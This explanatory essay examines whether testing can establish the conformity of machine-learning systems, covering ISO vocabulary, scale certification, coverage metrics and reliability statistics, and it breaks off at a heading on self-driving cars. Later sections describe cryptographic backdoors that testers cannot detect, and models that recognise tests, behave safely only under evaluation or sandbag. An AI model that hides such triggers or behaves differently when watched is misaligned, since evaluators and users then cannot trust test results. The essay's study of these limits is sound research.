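# Conformity assessment of machine-learning systems and the limits of testing

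## What is conformity assessment, and what does it assume about a product?

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or other object meets stated requirements. The CE mark on a toy and the approval of a shop scale both depend on it. Much of it happens before a product goes on sale, and much of it consists of testing samples. Regulators now want the same kind of demonstration for software that learned its behaviour from data, but people disagree about whether testing is enough. Some researchers argue that assessors must also examine the training data, the design and the organisation behind the software. Others answer that a statistically valid test is the only sound basis for a verdict. Both positions depend on what testing a sample can show, which is easiest to see with an ordinary product.

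### The vocabulary

The reference vocabulary for conformity assessment is ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object assessed can be nearly anything, including a service, a dataset, a design, a claim, or a person. An assessment that shows a product does not meet the requirements is still a conformity assessment.

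*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes the main activities and how they relate. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. Inspection examines a product, design or installation, and may rest on the inspector's professional judgement, which makes it more subjective. In an audit, assessors systematically review records and other information to find out how far an organisation or its processes meet the requirements. These three activities produce evidence. Attestation is the separate step of publicly stating that the object meets its requirements. The statement is called a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer makes it, and certification if an independent body does. Accreditation is an accreditation body's attestation that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent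 to do its job.

Validation has several meanings. In their standard for validation and verification bodies, ISO/IEC (2019) use it for confirming that a claim is plausible for its intended purpose, and verification for confirming that a claim is correctly stated. "This device will work in dimly lit shops" calls for validation, while "this device made 30 errors in 1,000 trials last March" calls for verification. Engineers use validation for evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use, as in the entry *validation* (2024) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. Machine-learning developers use the word in another sense, discussed below. "Test-based verification", a common term in the dispute over learning software, means judging a system by running it on chosen or sampled inputs and comparing its outputs with what was required. This use of "verification" is looser than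 ISO/IEC's.

ISO and IEC classify conformity assessment activities by who performs them. An activity is first-party if the provider of the object performs it, second-party if someone with a user's interest does, such as a purchaser or a consumer group, and third-party if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An assessment by a consultant whom the manufacturer hires and controls is still first-party. The most important third parties in European product law are notified bodies, independent organisations that an EU state has designated to carry out assessments the law requires.

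Carnahan and Phelps also distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test method for checking it, but lets the maker choose the material. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they do not hinder innovation. Requiring assessors to examine a learning system's data and design would partly depart from that preference, so anyone who proposes it needs to explain why testing the system's performance is not enough.

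### One scale for a whole series

Under *Directive 2014/31/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers scales of the kind found in shops, a manufacturer can apply for an EU-type examination. This assesses a type of scale without testing every scale at every load. The manufacturer gives a notified body the technical documentation and, usually, one or more specimens "representative of the production envisaged". The notified body studies the documents, confirms that the specimens match them, and carries out tests or has a laboratory do so. If the type passes, the notified body issues a certificate that can cover any number of scales of that type. The certificate lasts ten years and can be renewed.

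The requirements are numerical. For example, a scale in the "medium" accuracy class with a capacity of 15 kg and a verification interval of 5 g (the unit used to set its legal error limits) may be wrong by up to 2.5 g for loads up to 2.5 kg. The limit is 5 g for loads above 2.5 kg and up to 10 kg, and 7.5 g for loads above 10 kg. Once the scale is in service, the limits double. They apply to all possible loads, across a temperature range (−10 °C to +40 °C unless the manufacturer specifies another), and under normal fluctuations in the mains supply. Moving the load to a corner of the pan must make little difference to the reading.

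Type examination covers only the design, so a separate procedure has to check that the scales leaving the factory match the specimen. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, sets out the options in EU law. In one, a notified body assesses the factory's quality system, and in another, it examines every product or a random sample.

Even for scales, conformity assessment involves more than testing samples. The directive allows a form of type examination based on documents alone, with no specimen. WELMEC's *Application of module B* (2017), a guide from the cooperation of European legal metrology authorities, recommends this form mainly for minor modifications and for instruments whose critical parts have already passed tests elsewhere. So requiring assessors to look at the design is not new. With a scale, though, an engineer can use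 the drawings and some physics to predict fairly well how it will behave at loads that no one has tried.

### What the tests take for granted

Generalizing from one specimen and a limited set of loads to every scale and every load requires four assumptions. The directive does not list them, but its provisions show where each one is needed.

Conformity assessment requires a written specification and a way to tell whether an output meets it. For a weighing scale, the specification is the error limits in grams, and the tester places a reference weight on the scale and compares the display with its known mass. The reference weight is a test oracle, the testers' term for whatever provides the correct output for a given input.

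Conformity assessment assumes that the product stays the same. A manufacturer who modifies an approved type in a way that may affect its conformity must tell the notified body and obtain an addition to the certificate. According to a WELMEC guide, changing the design during the examination without the notified body's written agreement can invalidate the whole procedure. In the same guide, WELMEC recommends running the full set of tests on one individual instrument as far as practicable, and expects manufacturers to assess whether the software, parameters and data that matter for the measurement are safe from accidental and unauthorised changes.

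The directive explicitly requires results to be repeatable. If the same weight gave 1,000 g on one try and 1,040 g on the next, a single good reading would be weak evidence that the scale is accurate. Some scatter is tolerable because the tester can measure it by repeating the weighing.

The last and least visible assumption is that small changes of input cause small changes of output. The directive requires that a scale "react to small variations in the load", which excludes a sluggish scale but not one whose reading jumps. The requirement that the error limits hold at all loads does exclude jumps, but no laboratory can test every load. Laboratories rely instead on the mechanism, in which the part that carries the pan bends slightly more under slightly more weight. Suppose the error of the scale changes by at most *k* grams for each kilogram of load, and the laboratory tests at intervals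 of *h* kilograms. Any load between two test points lies within *h*/2 of one of them, so its error can exceed the worst error in the tests by at most *kh*/2, which is half a gram when *k* = 1 and *h* = 1. Without a bound on *k*, good readings at 3 kg and 4 kg place no limit on the error at 3.5 kg.

Ordinary software already violates this last assumption. A scale that also computes prices can charge the saffron price for apples if one digit of the product code is wrong. But a programmer wrote the rule that links codes to prices, and an assessor can read it.

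### How software learns

With a camera above the pan, the scale could recognise the fruit by itself. Rules for what an apple looks like are hard to write, so a developer starts with a model, a mathematical function that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label. The model's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer also collects correctly labelled photographs. Training means adjusting the parameters until the model's outputs agree with those labels as well as possible.

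In symbols, write the photographs as *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, their labels as *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and the model with parameters θ as *f*_θ. Training looks for a θ that makes the average penalty small:

*L*(θ) = (1/*n*) · Σ ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label. In the usual method, a program works out which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the penalty, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody chooses the final values by hand. A small model may have thousands of parameters, and large language models have billions.

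A low penalty on the training photographs proves little, because a model with enough parameters can largely memorise them. Developers therefore split the data. Of 10,000 photographs, they might use 8,000 for training and 1,000 for comparing versions of the model, and set the last 1,000 aside until the end as test data. (The middle portion is called validation data, which is the extra meaning of "validation" promised above.) The error rate on the test data is a fair estimate of the error rate on new photographs only if the new photographs come from the same kind of situation as the old ones and nobody looked at the test data while making earlier choices. A frozen model is one whose parameters no longer change once it is in use.

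### Which activity for which part

A scale with a fruit recogniser gives an assessor several things to look at. Kuch and Kirmes, in *AI Certification*, writing from the German accreditation body DAkkS, match each part of an AI system to the activities that suit it:

- For the organisation that provides or uses the system, the activity is an audit of its management system.
- A dataset can undergo inspection or testing.
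- The model can undergo inspection, testing or validation.
- The software through which users interact with the system can undergo inspection or testing, and so can the hardware.
- The AI system as a whole, with all its components, is the object of certification, which includes surveillance and monitoring after the certificate is issued.

Each activity has its own ISO/IEC standard for the bodies that perform it: 17021-1 for audits of management systems, 17020 for inspection, 17025 for laboratory testing, 17029 for validation and 17065 for product certification. This mapping is general, and the EU AI Act has its own rules about which assessments a provider must undergo. For the fruit recogniser, an auditor might examine how the company handles complaints about wrong labels, an inspector could check whether the photographs include bruised apples, and a laboratory could run the model on its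 own photographs.

Kuch and Kirmes conclude from this that the framework for conformity assessment is largely ready for AI and needs no new standards at this level. They find that agreed quantities to measure, and agreed methods for measuring them, are still missing. This is a significant concession, because "Model: testing" remains only an entry in a list until someone has settled what a laboratory should measure and what result is good enough. They also accept that assessors can examine complex "black-box" models, such as deep neural networks, only indirectly, through management systems and monitoring, and they call certificates for AI management systems "the only trust anchor available" for such models. Such an audit can show that a company has a sensible procedure for catching mistakes, but it does not measure how many mistakes the scale makes.

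### Learned, random, changing

Arguments about assessing AI often run together three properties that can occur separately.

Behaviour is learned when it comes from parameters set in training rather than from rules written by a programmer, as the fruit recogniser's does. Learned behaviour need not be random or change over time. If the developer freezes the recogniser and the computation runs the same way every time, the same photograph will get the same label today and in five years, whether or not the label is right.

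A system is non-deterministic when it can give different outputs for the same input under the same conditions. A system can be non-deterministic without learning. For example, a customs program that randomly picks one traveller in fifty for a bag search could be ten lines of handwritten code that stay unchanged for a decade.

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after approval, because it keeps learning or because somebody updates it. For example, a heating controller might follow handwritten rules that the manufacturer updates every autumn. Each version always responds to a given temperature in the same way and learns nothing, but the controller is adaptive because the version running in December differs from the one an assessor approved in spring.

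Systems often combine these properties. A typical chatbot has all three because its parameters come from training, it picks its words partly at random, and its provider replaces the model from time to time. A spam filter that retrains every night is learned and adaptive, but between retrainings it can treat identical messages the same way.

Distinguishing randomness, adaptation and learning matters because each weakens a different assumption behind the testing of scales. With randomness, the same test can give different results, so the natural response is to repeat it and count the outcomes. An adaptive system changes over time, so no amount of testing Monday's version can establish how Tuesday's will behave. Learning by itself leaves the system repeatable and fixed, but it removes the written rules, which were the engineer's reason to expect that the system behaves similarly between test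 points and at them. The specification often lacks detail too, because people turn to learning when they cannot write down what they want.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that examining only the product is "inconclusive", especially for continuously learning or black-box systems, and that assessors must also examine the organisation. They reason that continuous learning may change a system or degrade its performance, and that black-box behaviour may be hard to predict. Only the second reason applies to a fruit recogniser whose model is fixed after training. To support it, they cite work on explainability, but they do not calculate how much testing could establish about such a model.

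The same blurring appears in legislation. Jacobs and colleagues note that the EU's Machinery Regulation prescribes third-party assessment for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures safety functions. "Self-evolving" could mean that the behaviour emerged from training, or that it keeps changing in use. A frozen model fits only the first reading, so the interpretation can determine whether its manufacturer has to involve a notified body.

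## Why is learned behaviour harder to test than written code?

Many researchers hold that tests alone cannot justify approving a machine-learning model for serious uses, even if the model never changes after approval and always gives the same output for the same input. They mean different things by this, and each version of the claim needs different evidence.

### The claim and who makes it

Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta argue in *Testing ML-based Systems* (2021) that a learned model's program code is generic and simple, but that the parameters produced by training are a major source of failures and "nearly impossible to test on a systematic basis". They therefore want testers to examine the training data and the training process as well. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues hold a related view and want assessors to look at the organisation too.

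A stronger version appears in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The safety case was an argument that a Google DeepMind model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. According to the review's counter-case, black-box tests, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, cannot give enough assurance for a system that could cause severe harm. Such systems typically need failure probabilities of about one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate that by black-box testing alone. This point comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, and it applies equally to conventional safety-critical systems because it concerns how much evidence tests can supply.

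The strongest form is a set of theorems by Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. Suppose the fruit recogniser works well except in the yellow light of evening markets. Inputs on which a model misbehaves in this way are called triggers. Write ε for the share of triggers among the test inputs, δ for their share in use, *L* for the extra harm per trigger on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* for the number of tests. Srivastava assumes that the tester draws test inputs at random and that the faulty model behaves exactly like a sound one on everything except triggers. Then every method of estimating the harm in use has a worst-case expected error of at least

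(δ*L*/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

With ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.1, *L* = 1 and *m* = 1,000, the tester has a 90% chance of never seeing a trigger. The bound is about 2.3 percentage points when the true harm is either zero or 10%.

The bound depends on the gap between ε and δ. If the tester could draw photographs from actual use, ε would equal δ, about 100 of the 1,000 photographs would show evening light, and the bound would shrink to almost zero. Srivastava rules this out by assuming that black-box testers cannot access inputs from actual use. So the theorem is mainly about unrepresentative tests. The comparison with evaluators who look inside the model is also uneven, because Srivastava lets them sample from actual use, which would help black-box testers too.

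A second theorem covers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. The guaranteed error is then only (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), about 0.002 percentage points in the example. Srivastava acknowledges that triggers can be much more common in use than in such tests only if someone in the deployment environment has privileged information, such as a secret key. The claim is hardest to rebut in that situation, which resembles a backdoor.

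### Two crises of certification

The worry that tests suit one generation of software but not the next is older than machine learning. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) traces test-based certification of software to the Orange Book, criteria that the US Department of Defense issued in 1985 for evaluating the security of computer systems. In the classic scheme, an authority names the application to certify, a property such as confidentiality, and a way of collecting evidence, such as a set of test cases. An accredited laboratory then runs the tests.

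The first crisis, which Anisetti and colleagues date to 2012 in one place and to the middle of the decade in another, came with applications assembled from services over a network. An application could use different services each time it ran, so the combination a laboratory had tested might never run again. A research project called ASSERT4SOA pointed out that people live in certified houses and drive certified cars, and asked "why would you use an uncertified service?" Researchers responded by certifying individual services and inferring the properties of the whole application from those certificates. They also supplemented testing with monitoring, repeating checks as the services changed.

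Machine learning brought the second crisis. According to Anisetti and colleagues, the earlier solution does not work for it because that solution needs components with clear, unambiguous behaviour and properties that people can define separately from the method of checking them. For example, the "robustness" of a malware detector has no agreed meaning until somebody specifies how to craft the altered inputs it must withstand. Anisetti and colleagues propose assessing the training data, the training process and the model separately.

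The two crises are less alike than they appear. Service-based applications were hard to certify because they kept changing, which a frozen model does not do. Anisetti and colleagues also cite non-determinism, which a frozen model need not have either. But even a frozen model differs from written code in that an algorithm inferred its rules from data, as Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* They reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 and concluded that no method yet existed for certifying machine-learning systems in the strict sense, in which a third party gives written assurance that a system meets specified requirements.

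### No rule to compare the answer with

*Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) describes learning as conventional development in reverse. Conventional development starts with a specification, which testers use to choose inputs and work out the expected outputs. In learning, the developer supplies examples, and an algorithm searches for rules that connect inputs to outputs. It is usually unclear at the start whether adequate rules exist.

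*Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) discusses how to test a component that recognises German traffic signs. The labelled images specify the expected behaviour for only a sample of possible inputs. It would be unreasonable to require the component to recognise every stop sign, so the requirement becomes a probability, such as 91%. When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can trace the failure to a faulty line and repair it, but Jöckel and colleagues find no equivalent of such a fault in a learned model. If the overall result is too low, the developer has to construct a new model. The tester then needs new test data, because knowledge of the old data could influence the new model.

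Large language models pose the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a tester who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard but learns nothing about which component failed or how to improve it. This makes repair harder, but it matters less for deciding whether a system passes, since a laboratory can reject a shop scale without knowing which part is defective.

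Sometimes the correct answer for a single input is hard to obtain. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, trace this lack of a test oracle back to Weyuker, who described "non-testable" conventional programs in 1982. They think non-determinism makes the problem worse for machine learning. That doesn't apply to a fruit recogniser that has stopped learning, because it gives the same image the same label every time, and a person can see whether the fruit is an apple. The difficulty depends on the task. Jöckel and colleagues mention cancer therapy, where finding out whether a treatment succeeded can involve observing a complex process. When a lender refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

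Testers have partial substitutes for an oracle. They can run several systems built for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error, although Marijan and Gotlieb note that separate implementations can contain the same mistakes. They can also alter an input in a way that should have a known effect and check for that effect. For example, darkening a photograph slightly should leave its label unchanged. Both methods can reveal an inconsistency but not the right answer. For tasks that people do well, paying people to label more test cases is often better, though slow.

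### Why running all the code shows so little

Since nobody can test every input, programmers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once, and branch coverage is the share of alternatives at decision points that at least one test took. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, also calls for tests of the individual conditions that contribute to a decision. These measures expose gaps in testing, so if a pricing program has a special rule for saffron that no test has triggered, the coverage report will show an unused line.

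A neural network has hardly any lines of code written for particular cases. It passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, which combine their inputs according to learned parameters, and the same code runs whether the photograph shows an apple or a pear. In the experiments of *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run all the code for every network. Reading the parameters does not help much either. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) points out that certifiers expect to trace each requirement to code and back again, and that nobody can trace requirements to the parameters of a network's intermediate layers like this.

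The proposal in *DeepXplore* was to count neurons instead of lines. For a set of test inputs *T* and a threshold *t*, neuron coverage is

NC(*T*, *t*) = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (all neurons)

The ten inputs that ran all the code covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in the networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Neuron coverage could therefore distinguish a small test set from a large one, which line coverage could not. These figures do not show whether raising neuron coverage would find more errors.

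In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard methods for generating misleading inputs so that the inputs would also activate more neurons. They applied these methods to eight models for reading digits, recognising objects and steering a car, producing 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and defect detection, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 cases. The experiment covers only one kind of error, because it counted a successful attack on the model as a defect. The researchers stress that they found a lack of correlation, not proof that neuron coverage is useless.

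An earlier short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), offers an explanation for the previous good results. The generators that raised coverage also searched for misleading inputs, and that search, rather than the higher coverage, probably uncovered the errors.

Later criteria have other problems. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage, which measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary across the tests and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that it lacks properties that programmers expect of any coverage measure. For example, if a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing reduces coverage. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring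 any test that fails to raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the experiments. The measure also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues still see a use for it in guiding programs that generate tests, but it would be a poor condition for a certificate.

### A correct answer does not vouch for its neighbours

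A laboratory can trust a scale between two tested loads because it knows roughly how fast the error can change. It has no comparable assurance about how a learned model behaves between tested inputs. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), on automated driving, links this weakness to the main strength of machine learning, which is that a large enough network can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs, including very irregular ones.

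A classifier has to change its label somewhere between an apple and a pear, but it may do so where a person sees no change. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Marijan and Gotlieb credit Szegedy and colleagues with observing that classifiers are vulnerable to such inputs, and list cases in images, speech and text. In one experiment, researchers inserted sentences into the passages of a reading-comprehension test, which lowered the models' score, a combination of precision and recall, from 75% to 36%.

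Searching for adversarial examples can prove a model vulnerable but cannot prove it safe, because a search that finds nothing may have been too weak, as Marijan and Gotlieb point out about defences. How much this matters to an assessment depends on the requirement. If a shop only wants to know how often the recogniser mislabels ordinary fruit, it can find out from a random sample of ordinary photographs, even if each photograph has an adversarial neighbour that no customer will ever produce. If the requirement is that nobody can fool the recogniser into charging the apple price for saffron, the same sample is almost worthless.

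### Behaviour that tests cannot find

Adversarial examples arise without anyone planning them, whereas a backdoor is a way to change a model's output that whoever trains the model builds in deliberately and keeps the key to. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on data it has kept back and finds it accurate, but the company can sell applicants a small change to their data, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

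Their first theorem concerns testers who can only query the model. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and their existence is a basic assumption of modern cryptography. Under this assumption, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to the result of *any* training procedure, and no efficient tester without the trainer's secret key can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the key. The trainer adds a signature check that treats one part of each input to the model as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check sets the model's output. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature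 to trigger the backdoor.

This proves that tests can miss something important, however many a laboratory runs. It also supports looking inside the model, because nobody has tried to hide the signature check from an inspector in this construction.

The second theorem shows that this reassurance does not hold in a special case. Random Fourier Features is a training method that draws the first layer of a small network at random and learns only the last. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a malicious trainer can replace the random numbers with others that look random but contain a secret pattern. If certain problems about geometric lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient inspector can detect the replacement, even with access to every parameter and all the training data. Checking that the company ran the prescribed training program on the prescribed data would not help either,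 unless the bank also made sure that the random numbers were generated honestly. So some of the proposed additions to testing can fail here, just as testing itself can.

Both theorems assume a dishonest trainer, and neither is evidence that such hidden rules appear by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second a proof of concept. Most networks in use are far more complex than the ones it covers, and their developers go on adjusting all the layers after the random start. The backdoored model must also be about as accurate on ordinary data as an honestly trained one, or the bank would notice. The bank's estimate of the error rate therefore remains correct for applicants who do not have the key.

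This kind of protection also depends on how the backdoor is inserted. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trainer who acts only by putting false labels in the training data cannot obtain it. If a model can learn the secret condition from labelled examples, so can a defender who has full access to the model and as many examples as the attacker used. Getting those examples may be difficult, however, and the proof covers reconstructing a backdoor's condition, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

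### When the system recognises the test

A system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. Hand-written code can do this too. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests. Because engineers had written that software, investigators could look for the rule in the code. In a learned model, the same distinction could lie somewhere in the parameters without anyone having intended it.

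The counter-case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises the possibility of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. If a capable model may have done so, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do, so failure at a dangerous task no longer proves that it can't do the task. This is a serious problem for a requirement such as "this model cannot help an attacker", but hardly any problem for a fruit recogniser, which has no incentive to underperform.

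Srivastava points to emerging evidence that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and behave safely only when tested. The inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour in such a model would be rare in tests and common in use, which is the gap between ε and δ that the first theorem assumes.

### Ordinary software defeats exhaustive testing too

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that written code has many of the same problems. Felderer and Ramler observe that nobody can completely test even a moderately complex system, with or without AI. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and at a billion tests per second a laboratory would need almost 600 years to try them all. Remote Agent, a handwritten program on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, locked up in flight in 1999 because of a coincidence of timing that had never occurred in testing. Neuron coverage has given disappointing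 results, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite similar doubts about whether conventional code coverage correlates with finding more defects.

Testing everything was impossible and oracles were sometimes missing before machine learning, but people could fall back on reading the code. A programmer can trust the adding program without 600 years of testing, because they can read it and see that it treats all numbers alike. The fruit recogniser has no such code to read. Its designers cannot say in advance where its behaviour changes, and nobody has yet found a coverage measure that reliably shows which behaviour the tests have missed.

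Random sampling is least affected by this loss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that AI systems, which draw statistical conclusions by design, can only be evaluated with statistical methods, and that test data must therefore be complete and representative of the system's operating environment. A random sample can yield an error rate even if testers cannot read the system's rule and similar inputs produce different results. But testers need inputs like those in actual use and someone who can label them correctly.

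## How much can a test campaign prove about a frozen model?

Random sampling needs photographs of fruit from randomly chosen moments at real shop counters, and people who can label every photograph correctly. Suppose a laboratory has both. The fruit recogniser is frozen and always gives the same photograph the same label. The laboratory can then calculate how many photographs the recogniser must label correctly before anyone can claim that it rarely fails.

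### Counting tests without a failure

Let *q* be the unknown probability that the recogniser mislabels a randomly chosen photograph. If the photographs are independent of each other, the recogniser gets *n* of them right in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The laboratory wants to claim that *q* is below some limit *p*. A recogniser that does not deserve the claim has *q* ≥ *p*, so it survives all *n* tests with probability at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make the claim with confidence *C*, the laboratory needs that probability to be no more than 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives

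*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence the numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so the laboratory needs roughly 3/*p* tests. If the limit is a rate per hour, then by the same reasoning the laboratory needs roughly 3 divided by that rate in hours of testing.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 inputs | 2,995 tests |
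| Fewer than 1 failure in a million inputs | about 3 million tests |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years |

Showing with 99% confidence that a program's failure probability is below one in a million takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, according to *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). Many small embedded programs can easily run that many tests.

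The derivation does not depend on how many parameters the model has, how many inputs are possible, or whether similar inputs get similar outputs. A laboratory therefore does not need to assume that good results at two test points imply good results at the points in between, an assumption that fails for learned software. This is the best argument for testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes how engineers have long used the method for hardware, often with very few runs because each run is expensive. According to one work cited there, 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula requires 22, so the lower number must come from some further assumption about the product.

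"95% confidence" means that a recogniser at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. The chance that a recogniser that passed is good can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many bad ones developers submit.

A single failure changes the numbers considerably. If the laboratory allows one failure, a bad recogniser can pass in two ways, and the requirement at 95% confidence becomes

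(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* ≈ 4.7/*p*, or about 4,740 tests for a limit of one in 1,000. One failure in 2,995 tests would support the same claim with only 80% confidence. The laboratory also has to choose its plan beforehand. If it starts with 2,995 tests and extends the series to 4,740 only when it sees a failure, a recogniser exactly at the limit gets two chances and passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

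A test that allows no failures can also reject good models. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 photographs, a recogniser that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests and being rejected. Under the longer plan that allows one failure, its chance of rejection drops to about 8%.

All these figures assume independent tests. If the laboratory takes 100 photographs of each of 30 crates of apples, its 3,000 photographs are equivalent to far fewer than 3,000 independent ones. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of photographs per crate and ρ is the correlation between results within a crate. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 photographs are equivalent to about 59 independent ones.

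The problem is worse when the strength of the correlation between test outcomes is unknown. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who cannot rule out that all the test inputs were easy may need an infeasible number of tests. The assessor needs other evidence to exclude that possibility. A few early failures can help, because later successes then prove that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated.

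### One failure in a billion hours

The last row of the table is best known from civil aviation, where the usual requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

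Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing to this level would take. A program does not wear out, and it either handles a given input correctly or does not. Its failures look random because its inputs come from the outside world. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

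Butler and Finelli then asked whether finding and repairing bugs would achieve the required reliability sooner. In an earlier experiment, six stages of repair had reduced one program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. They extended this trend to the level an aircraft needs and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

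Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a perfect test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of another million. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million afterwards must already expect nearly a million before the test begins.

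Such a belief could come from the design or the development process, which is where critics of testing want assessors to look. Littlewood and Strigini found that evidence too weak as well. Suppose a development method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all ten of its previous uses. An observer with no earlier opinion should give the eleventh system a probability of 11/12, or 92%, of being ultra-reliable, which is far from near-certainty. Even that figure is generous, because it assumes that the eleventh project resembles the others and that somebody has verified the ten successes. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they thought it would not help enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

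The argument from ultra-high reliability shows that tests alone cannot justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours, for either learned or handwritten software. It does not show that examining the design can justify the claim, though people often read more into the argument than it supports. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to people who cited their work to defend certifying aircraft software by good practice without a probabilistic justification. They wrote that if nobody can support a requirement with evidence, society can decline to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a weaker requirement at first.

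They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. But Hamlet and Voas, quoted in *STADS* (2018), thought that anything beyond 100 million failure-free runs would probably remain "forever untestable". The limit depends on the system, however. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that it met the aviation requirement. They set this case aside because real-time systems such as flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second.

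Many frozen models are closer to the slow case. A model that reads medical scans may see a few dozen a day, while a computer can run it on thousands of stored scans in an hour. The bottleneck is then knowing the right answers. If a person needs ten seconds to label a photograph of fruit, three million photographs take more than 8,000 hours of work. If that person mislabels one photograph in 1,000, the test set contains 3,000 wrong labels, and a claim of one error in a million depends on finding them. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that simulation had made long test runs feasible for software in general, so the main doubt was now whether the test oracle was right.

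### Test miles for self-driving cars

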